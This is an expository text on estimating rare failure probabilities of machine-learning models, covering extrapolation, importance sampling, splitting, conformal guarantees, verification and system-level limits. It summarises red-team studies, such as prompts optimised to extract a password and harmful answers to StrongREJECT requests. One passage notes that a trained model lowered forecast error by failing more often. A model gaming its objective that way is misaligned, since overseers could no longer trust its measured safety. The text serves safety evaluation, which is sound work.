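Two models can have identical evaluation scores even if one fails with probability one in a million and the other with probability 90% on a rare kind of input missing from the evaluation set. A forecast based only on those scores will be the same for both models, so it will be badly wrong for at least one of them. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution instead of a straight line can correct for curvature, but it still gives both models the same forecast.

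If the rare kind makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the chance that it is absent from $m$ evaluation inputs but present among $n$ deployment inputs is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big].$$

A kind of input that makes up one in 100,000 has a 99% chance of being absent from $m=1{,}000$ evaluation inputs and then appearing among $n=1{,}000{,}000$ deployment inputs. By the rule of three, if a particular kind is missing from an evaluation set of 1,000, it makes up at most about 0.3% of the distribution, with 95% confidence. A million deployment inputs could still include 3,000 of that kind, and the bound doesn't limit how dangerous they are.

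Requests on the same topic may still differ in kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, can change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. They measured failure probabilities by importance sampling, and also report accurate forecasts of average and worst-case harm for requests they had not tested. But an evaluation set with only one wording of each request may miss the wording most likely to cause a failure.

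A developer can account for some differences between evaluation and deployment by making an outside assumption that the chance of exceeding any high score is at most $\rho$ times as large in deployment as in evaluation. The score that one deployment input in $n$ exceeds is then no higher than the score that one evaluation input in $\rho n$ exceeds, so the developer can forecast for $\rho n$ inputs instead of $n$. This is the tail version of the earlier density-ratio bound, and it can likewise fail if deployment contains a dangerous kind of input that the evaluation distribution lacks.

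### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small set that represents the evaluation and a large set that represents deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the forecast's squared error.

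A model could make its failures predictable by failing more often. In one early run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability on new tasks rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore adjusts a score only when the adjustment would lower the score.

The first main test was a game in which a small language model must not reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts ended with text that an automated search had optimised to extract the password. There was an 82% chance that a set of 44 evaluation prompts would contain none of these and the 891 deployment prompts would contain at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training only to reduce leaks, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut it by a factor of less than 6.

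In the second test, an agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to improve the agent's performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only when the forecast was corrected after training, reducing the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

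Part of these gains may come from squeezing the scores together, since errors shrink when the scores hardly differ, even if the tail is still badly shaped. When Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the squeezing in a harder version of the password game, the main method's forecasts were worse than before training. A gentler version of the method, which limits both squeezing and changes to the model, cut the unadjusted squared error by a factor of 4.4 in that game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Most of its gain remained after the adjustment.

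The method still needs examples of the dangerous inputs. The optimised prompts and the layouts with traps were rare in each small evaluation set, but the training collection included both, and the new tasks were of the same kinds. A developer who knows of a rare danger can train a model so that small tests forecast it better. If the training collection also lacks examples of the danger, the model can't learn about it from this training.

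## Sampling methods that make rare failures frequent

A developer who controls a test can draw inputs or outputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then correct the estimate for the change in distribution. The estimate then uses observed failures instead of extrapolating from ordinary results with an assumed tail, but the new distribution has to include every important kind of failure.

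### Importance sampling

Let $p(x)$ be the density of inputs in use and $h(x)$ the per-input failure probability. For any other density $q$ that is positive wherever failures can occur, the failure rate is

$$\mu=\int h(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\int h(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx .$$

The tester therefore draws inputs from $q$, counts each failure as $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$ and each success as zero, and averages over all the draws. This estimate is unbiased for every such $q$, but its variance depends heavily on the choice of $q$.

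Suppose a model fails whenever a standard normal input exceeds $\gamma=4.753$, which happens once in a million draws. The tester samples instead from a normal distribution with mean $\gamma$ and the same standard deviation. Half of the draws now fail. The weight is $w(x)=e^{-\gamma x+\gamma^2/2}$, which is about 1 in 81,000 at the threshold and smaller beyond it. The mean square of the weighted results is

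$$\int_\gamma^\infty\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx=e^{\gamma^2}S(2\gamma)\approx6.39\times10^{-12},$$

where $S$ is the normal survival function. Subtracting $\mu^2=10^{-12}$ gives the variance of one draw.

| | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a draw fails | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 |
| Variance of one draw, divided by $\mu^2$ | 1,000,000 | 5.4 |
| Draws needed for a standard error of 10% | 100 million | 540 |

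If each input either always fails or never does, the ideal $q$ is the original distribution restricted to the failures. Every weight then equals $\mu$, so a single draw gives $\mu$ exactly. But writing down this distribution requires knowing $\mu$, so practical methods approximate it.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. It needs a score $s(x)$ that measures how close an input comes to causing a failure, with failure at $s(x)\ge L_K$. For increasing levels $L_1<\dots<L_K$, and with $L_0=-\infty$,

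$$P(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, apply an adaptive version to neural networks:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs and score them.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the inputs reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level. A further acceptance rule keeps the copies distributed like the original inputs above that level.
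5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches failure, then multiply the fractions that survived.

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure takes six levels if one in ten samples passes each level. If the samples at each level were independent, each estimated fraction would have a relative variance of $9/N$ with $N$ samples, and the product of the six would have about $54/N$. A standard error of 10% would then need 5,400 samples per level, or 32,400 in total. For a one-in-a-trillion failure, the total only quadruples, while plain sampling needs a million times as many draws. The random steps add more computation, and Webb and colleagues used up to 1,000 per copy in most of their tests.

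One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 specified properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of them. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling. On image classifiers, where a violation was a small random alteration that changed the label, the two methods agreed whenever violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

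If no failure exists, the levels keep rising indefinitely, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. A reported zero therefore means "below the minimum", and failures may still exist that a user could find by searching deliberately.

A poor score can also produce misleading estimates. Lancelin and colleagues used a related method to study heatwaves in a climate model, copying promising simulations and stopping others. When they scored each simulation by its current temperature, the estimates levelled off beyond about once in 100 years, falsely suggesting an upper limit on heatwaves. When they used an AI model's forecasts as the score, 400 simulations gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The same AI model gave wrong heatwave frequencies on its own, but here it only ranked the simulations, while the climate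 model simulated the physics.

### Agents, vehicles and single words

When a model rarely fails, there are few examples from which to learn where it fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) therefore used records of the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often, to train a network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. They studied two agents, one that drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and one that controlled a simulated human body and failed if it fell.

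| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% confidence. The method reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of up to 3,100, but the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 14 to 34. The gain is smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover all the failures, while a search can stop at the first one. If starting condition $x$ fails with probability $f(x)$, the variance of the estimate is smallest when $q$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. A condition that is 100 times as likely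 to fail should therefore be sampled only 10 times as often, relative to $p(x)$. The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, estimated how often a driving system comes dangerously close to a collision in simulated motorway traffic. They repeatedly ran simulations, picked out the most dangerous, and shifted the sampling distribution towards them. This made dangerous events 2 to 20 times as common. For a system that drove from camera images, 50,000 simulations gave a standard error of 1.8 per 100,000, compared with 4.6 for plain sampling. Learning the distribution took another 20,000 simulations. For a second system, the learning took 500,000 simulations, and plain sampling with the same total number of simulations would have been more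 precise. The method's gains are far smaller than the factor of 186,000 in the normal example, where the tester knew exactly where the failures were.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating how often random inputs would lead a small language model to choose a particular token. The models always chose their most probable next token. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling beat methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. Fitting a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

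However, their accuracy measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies splitting to the network's internal activity, beat or roughly matched the best extrapolation when over- and underestimates counted about equally. The extrapolation did better when underestimates counted much more, because its errors were mostly overestimates. The splitting method also assumes a distribution for the internal activity. In matched comparisons, assuming a normal distribution instead of a Student t typically made the loss about five times as large.

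### Harmful answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues fix a request and study how often a language model's random answers to it are harmful, whereas in Wu and Hilton's work the randomness comes from the inputs. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any tricks to get around the model's safeguards. A second language model judged the answers. The table compares a single answer, built from the most probable token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

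| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judged on a single answer, Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B, but repeated sampling shows a clear difference between them. New failures keep appearing with more samples, similar to the power-law pattern in repeated attempts.

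To measure these probabilities with less computation, Angell and colleagues drew answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The altered model has to produce harmful answers often while staying close to the original, so they used a tenth of the requests to choose it from many candidates.

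The estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, and helped most when the fault was rare.

The check is weaker for the rarest failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful answer on average, and the comparison left out requests whose samples contained none. Some estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 plain samples can't confirm them.

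The large effect of rewording mentioned earlier comes from a test in which another language model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. One request to Phi-4 had an estimated failure probability of about one in a million, but the estimate for its most dangerous rewording was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select an overestimate, but plain sampling of the most dangerous rewordings gave results that agreed with the estimates.

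### Heavy-tailed weights and missed failures

An answer's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so weights can be heavy-tailed for the same reason that compounding errors can. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The weights are then roughly log-normal, with a variance about 3,000 times their squared mean. About 0.2% of the answers contribute half of the expected total weight. With 1,000 samples, a tester depends on two or three answers for half of the result, and will usually get an estimate that is too low.

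A test can look precise even when it has missed most of the failures. In the normal example, suppose the model also fails on inputs below −4 and the tester doesn't know this. The true failure rate is then 33 per million. Only about one draw in $10^{18}$ from the shifted distribution falls below −4, so 540 draws will almost certainly give an estimate near one per million, with an apparent standard error of 10%. The estimate is still correct on average over endless repetitions, because each of the rare draws below −4 would have a weight above ten trillion.

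*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The estimate settles near the probability of the failures that the sampler reaches, and the usual check on its precision does not reveal the missing ones. Drawing a tenth of the sample from the original distribution limits every weight to 10, but the tester would still need about 300,000 draws in total to expect one failure below −4. Arief and colleagues suggest learning a region that contains all the failures and estimating its probability, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Their guarantee assumes that any input more extreme than a failing one also fails, which would be hard to justify for requests in English.

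The judge's mistakes also limit how accurate the estimate can be. If the true rate of harmful answers is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, drawing more samples will only bring the estimate closer to 11 per million. Such mistakes could also inflate the results for repeated sampling. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of completely safe requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a much lower rate of false alarms. If they were equally likely on every answer, a rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have pushed its figure above 17.9%. Failures that the judge never detects are missing from the estimate, which makes it too low.

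Finally, the method works by causing failures, which is acceptable for text that nobody acts on but not for a car on a public road or an agent with access to a real bank account. Testers must simulate those cases, and the results depend on how faithful the simulation is. For example, O'Kelly and colleagues' accident probabilities are meaningful only if their model of human traffic is accurate.

### When to prefer sampling to extrapolation

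Sampling is the better choice when a tester can safely provoke failures, recognise them, and either calculate the weights or move samples towards failure. It also produces examples of failures that developers can study and correct. Lancelin and colleagues compared sampling with extreme value theory, using 400 simulations for each. For heatwaves expected about once in 10,000 years, the uncertainty from extrapolating with extreme value theory was up to four times as large as that from sampling.

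Extrapolation is more useful when the only evidence is a record of past errors, or when the supplier doesn't release the model's parameters, which Angell and colleagues' method requires. It can also help when failures are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of about $2^{-256}$.

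A developer can also combine the two approaches by using importance sampling to measure the failure probability of each test request, then forecasting the worst probability in a larger set, as Jones and colleagues did from the highest scores. Angell and colleagues made their accurate forecasts for untested requests in a similar way, using 30% of the rewordings to predict the risk in the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups, and the test provides little evidence about requests on new subjects.

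## Guarantees that assume no shape for the errors

Extrapolating from the largest errors requires an assumption about the tail, and importance sampling requires a sampler that reaches every important kind of failure. Other methods need neither. Conformal prediction ranks past errors to limit how often new ones exceed a threshold. Formal verification proves that a network has a given property on a whole set of inputs. Engineers can also limit what an output can do, whether it is right or wrong. Chebyshev's inequality also works for any shape of error distribution, but guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million with it requires a threshold of 1,000 standard deviations.

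### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction puts a range around a model's output that contains the correct value with a chosen probability. The developer picks a tolerable failure rate $\alpha$ and then:

1. fits the model, keeping $n$ other labelled examples for calibration
2. gives each calibration example a score, such as the size of the model's error
3. sets the threshold $q$ to the $k$-th smallest score, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$
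4. reports the range from $f(x)-q$ to $f(x)+q$ for each new input $x$.

With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha=10\%$, the threshold is the 90th smallest error.

By the rank argument that gave valid p-values for control charts, a new score that is exchangeable with the calibration scores is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. It is at most $q$ whenever its rank is $k$ or lower, so

$$P(s_{\text{new}}\le q)\;\ge\;\frac{k}{n+1}\;\ge\;1-\alpha .$$

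The guarantee holds for any error distribution and any model, though a poor model gets a wide range. For the learned model of molecular energies, a range of about ±4.7 kcal/mol would have contained the correct value for roughly 95% of similar molecules, despite the high kurtosis of the model's errors.

Guaranteeing a very low failure rate requires many calibration examples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the threshold is infinite if $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, because $k$ is then larger than $n$. With an infinite threshold, the range contains every possible value, so the guarantee is true but useless. A finite threshold for a failure rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 calibration examples.

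Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, just as the control chart's false-alarm rate was an average over baselines. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives how coverage varies between sets. A developer who wants 95% confidence in a rate below one in a million needs about three million examples, as with the $3/n$ bound.

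The guarantee still holds when errors are heavy-tailed, but the range becomes much wider. If errors are normal, reducing the failure rate from 5% to one in a million makes the range 2.5 times as wide. If they follow a power law with tail index 2, the same reduction makes it about 220 times as wide. The guarantee limits how often the correct value falls outside the range, but not how far outside.

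### Average coverage and coverage for each input

A range that covers 95% of cases on average can still fail every time on one kind of input. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) makes this point about subgroups in surveys. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) adds that no conformal method can generally guarantee exact coverage for each individual input. When inputs are continuous, the calibration data will almost never contain the exact input in question, and without further assumptions, errors on nearby inputs can't be used to predict its error.

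A partial remedy is to calibrate each group separately, a method covered in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) as Mondrian conformal prediction. Each group then needs its own examples. A guaranteed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 999 examples from the group, so if the group makes up 0.1% of inputs, a developer would have to collect about a million random examples. The developer must also know in advance which groups matter.

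### Conformal risk control

Some failures are worse than others, so a developer may prefer to limit an average loss. Conformal risk control does this by adjusting a setting $\lambda$ that makes a system more cautious as it rises, for instance by withholding more answers. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration example $i$. It must lie between 0 and a maximum $B$, and must never increase with $\lambda$. If $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average of these losses, the method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

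$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

The expected loss on a new exchangeable example is then at most $\alpha$. Let $\lambda^*$ be the smallest setting at which the average of all $n+1$ losses, including the new one, is at most $\alpha$. The formula uses the maximum $B$ in place of the unknown new loss, so the setting it gives is at least $\lambda^*$. Since the loss never increases with the setting, the new loss is no higher than at $\lambda^*$. By exchangeability, the expected new loss at $\lambda^*$ equals the expected average of all $n+1$ losses, which is at most $\alpha$.

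The formula can only work if $B/(n+1)\le\alpha$, so the method needs at least $B/\alpha-1$ examples. If the worst possible loss $B$ is a million times the tolerable average $\alpha$, the minimum is again 999,999 examples. If losses have no maximum, no amount of data is enough. A developer with heavy-tailed losses therefore needs a credible upper limit on them before using the method.

The guarantee also depends on losses never increasing with caution. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this requirement, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to $B$. Losses can increase with caution if, for example, a system withholds mostly correct answers, which can raise the share of wrong answers among those it gives. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one.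 This restores the guarantee but can make the system far more cautious than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives guarantees for procedures whose results change little when the data change by one example.

### Tail risks of language models

*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses conformal risk control to limit average measures, such as a language model's rate of safety violations, without access to the model's parameters. But the average can be low even when the worst answers are very bad. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the expected shortfall, which is the average over the worst fraction of cases. Its system generates several replies to a prompt, discards those that an automatic scorer rates above a threshold, and returns one of the rest. If none is left, it declines to answer.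 Human ratings of replies to a sample of prompts determine the threshold. The automatic scores need not match human ratings, although a poor match means generating more replies to find an acceptable one.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 10,000 prompts, with up to 32 replies each from the open language model Llama 2 7B. They used an existing toxicity model in place of human raters and a deliberately biased version of it as the automatic scorer. They set the threshold on 6,000 prompts and tested it on the other 4,000. Three ways of calculating the threshold all kept the average toxicity of the worst half, quarter and tenth of cases below targets between 0.15 and 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1.

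The least resource-intensive of the three uses a normal approximation for the estimated shortfall, so its guarantee holds only in the limit of many prompts. The approximation is reasonable here because toxicity scores are bounded and the worst tenth contains 600 calibration prompts. It would be less reasonable for the worst thousandth, which would contain only six.

A second version needs no such approximation but is very cautious. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, it treats the top 1.8% of cases as if they had the maximum possible score. Its upper limit on the average of the worst 1% is therefore that maximum, which the developer knew before collecting any data.

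*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control itself to expected shortfall, again for exchangeable data and losses that never increase with caution.

### When the data shift

All these guarantees can fail if new inputs differ from the calibration data. If correct answers stay the same and the developer knows the density ratio $w(x)$ between new and old inputs, weighting the calibration scores by $w$ restores coverage. *Design-based conformal prediction* does this for surveys, where the sampling plan gives the weights. The threshold is finite only if the new input's own share of the total weight is at most $\alpha$:

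$$\frac{w(x_{\text{new}})}{w(x_{\text{new}})+\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)}\le\alpha .$$

If the weights average 1, a one-in-a-million guarantee for an input 50 times as common in use as in calibration requires about 50 million calibration examples. For inputs that could never appear in calibration, the ratio of the two frequencies is infinite, and no number of examples is enough.

A developer who doesn't know the ratio can give more weight to recent examples, as in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). For independent data, the failure rate is at most $\alpha$ plus twice the weighted average total variation distance between the old distributions and the new one. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. A distance of 1% raises the bound by two percentage points. That may be tolerable when $\alpha$ is 10%, but not when it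 is one in a million, and nobody can measure a shift finely enough to rule out differences that matter at that level. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) similarly gives a guarantee with some loss of coverage when examples depend on one another.

Another approach adjusts the threshold after every output. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the score at time $t$ exceeds the threshold $q_t$ and 0 otherwise, and set

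$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta(e_t-\alpha)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^Te_t=\alpha+\frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta T}.$$

If scores lie between 0 and $B$ and $q_1\ge0$, the threshold never rises above $B+\eta$, so the failure rate over $T$ outputs is at most $\alpha+(B+\eta)/(\eta T)$. This holds for any sequence of inputs, even one an adversary chooses. With $\alpha=1\%$ and $\eta=B/100$, the rate is at most about 2% over 10,000 outputs. However, the method needs the correct answer after each output, and it widens the range only after a failure. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) develops an online method for expected shortfall and notes that controlling the tail is inherently difficult because the relevant events are the rarest.

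### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification works on the network itself instead of a sample of its errors. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the problem as follows. Given a network $\Phi$, a set of inputs $\mathcal X$ and a set of unsafe outputs $\mathcal S$, prove that

$$\Phi(x)\notin\mathcal S\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathcal X .$$

If the proof succeeds, the network never violates the property on $\mathcal X$, regardless of how the inputs are distributed within it. If 99.9% of the inputs in use fall in $\mathcal X$, the overall violation rate is at most 0.1%.

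A tiny network shows how verifiers work. Suppose its output is $y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$, and the claim is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 for $x$ between 0 and 2. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because they ignore that both units depend on the same $x$. A verifier can get tighter bounds by splitting the inputs at $x=1$. From 0 to 1, the second unit is off and $y=x$, which is at most 1. From 1 to 2, both units are on and $y=x-(x-1)=1$, so the claim is true for the whole range.

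Each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 such units could in principle require $2^{300}$ cases. Verifiers avoid most of them by computing good bounds before splitting. But verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains, so no known method is fast on every network. Many verifiers are therefore incomplete, meaning that they sometimes fail to prove a true property, though any property they do prove holds.

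*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports what current verification tools can do. The problems included 45 networks, each with 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has only five inputs. Tools had 116 seconds to check each property, whereas some of the original proofs took days. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the permitted changes to its input ranged from one pixel to the whole image. The transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, were much smaller, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on small images.

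Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main track, the winning tool correctly proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others, and had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool had 94 such results. By Ord and colleagues' argument, a verifier with error rates anywhere near these can't support a claim of one failure in a billion on its own. Verifiers also often assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their calculations, which can change a result that is close to a limit. A longer-term aim of the competition is to require proofs that another program can check.

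Language models are much harder to verify. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query such a model must, in the worst case, try every input. Practical proofs therefore need a more structured set of inputs, such as one defined by a formal grammar. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds on individual attention layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, for small changes around a few text samples. These bounds apply to the model's internal calculations and don't guarantee anything about the text it writes.

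The competition included two small text classifiers, one of which recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Each sentence becomes a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks a box around a sentence and its known rewordings, but a new rewording may fall outside it.

### Certified radii and randomised smoothing

For image classifiers, the usual property is that the predicted class stays the same when someone alters the image slightly. Randomised smoothing can guarantee this for a network of any size. It adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if the top class has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other class at most $p_B$, no change to the image shorter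 than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. Length here is the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof is similar to the earlier calculation of how much a shift can raise a failure rate. Changing the image by $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise by $\delta$. In the worst case, the noisy copies that get another class all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the shift. The top class then keeps probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which is above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=99\%$, the radius is 1.16. The normal distribution is safe to use here because the developer generates the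 noise.

The developer estimates $p_A$ by repeated sampling, so the limits of testing without failures apply again. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same class, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is above 99.93%. This limits the radius to $3.2\sigma$, and a million copies would raise it to only about $4.35\sigma$, even if they all agreed.

A different approach builds the guarantee into the network. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if changing the input by a distance $d$ changes its list of class scores by at most $Ld$. The gap between any two scores then changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Ld$, so the predicted class cannot change within a radius equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$. Computing this radius takes one run of the network, and the result is certain. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $L$, but for ordinary networks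 it is usually far too large to be useful. Developers therefore design and train networks whose layers each have a constant of 1.

The table gives recent results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at the stated size of change.

| Method and test images | Permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
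| Verification, small images (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 in every pixel | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Verification, small images (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 in every pixel | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Lipschitz network, ImageNet | length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz network, ImageNet | length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Randomised smoothing, ImageNet | length 1 | 79% | 64% |
| Randomised smoothing, ImageNet | length 3 | 68% | 29% |

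The verification results come from Ladner and colleagues, who allowed 1,000 seconds per image. At the smaller change, a wider network was more accurate on unaltered images (85.4%) but had lower certified accuracy (60.3%), and the verifier ran out of time on 14% of images. The Lipschitz results come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, who scaled such networks to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt* (2026). The smoothing results come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, who used a network to remove most of the noise before classification in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images at length 1 and 12% at length 3. The 2025 study tested only 100 images, so a result of 64% is consistent with a true figure between about 54% and 73%.

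A change of length 1 could move one pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each. The certificates don't cover a rotated image, a new camera or an unfamiliar object. Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently misreads a scan, the certificate guarantees that it will misread every similar scan too. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

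### Limits built into the system

If a system runs $N$ times, fails with probability $p$ each time, and does harm $s$ on average when it fails, the expected total harm is $Nps$. The chance of at least one failure is at most $Np$, even if failures depend on one another. A designer can limit the number of runs $N$, the failure probability $p$ or the average harm $s$ without knowing the shape of the model's error distribution.

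Capping a model's outputs can limit the damage from a single error. If a trading program can't place an order above $10,000, an ordinary purchase can't lose more than that, however wrong the model is. But the program can still place 1,000 bad orders, so the total needs a cap as well. A cap can also block a large action when one is needed, and it helps little when small outputs can do great harm.

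Abstention makes failures less frequent by withholding doubtful outputs, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs may help identify. In Chen and colleagues' data, with one choice of quality filters, the average toxicity of the worst remaining cases was 0.82 after removing the most toxic 1%, 0.36 after removing 10%, and 0.15 after removing 20%. These figures are a best case for abstention because the cases were ranked by the same scores used to measure the result. Abstention fails when the model is confidently wrong. At a million requests a day, withholding 20% also leaves 200,000 for people to handle or refuse.

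Control engineers often use a fallback, as in the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. A learned controller normally runs the system, but if the system approaches a dangerous state, a monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe, not match the learned one's abilities. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that engineers must design the switching rule for each use.

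For example, suppose a car has a top speed of 20 m/s, its brakes slow it by 5 m/s each second, and the monitor takes half a second to react. To stop before a stationary obstacle, the car needs

$$20\times0.5+\frac{20^2}{2\times5}=50\text{ metres}.$$

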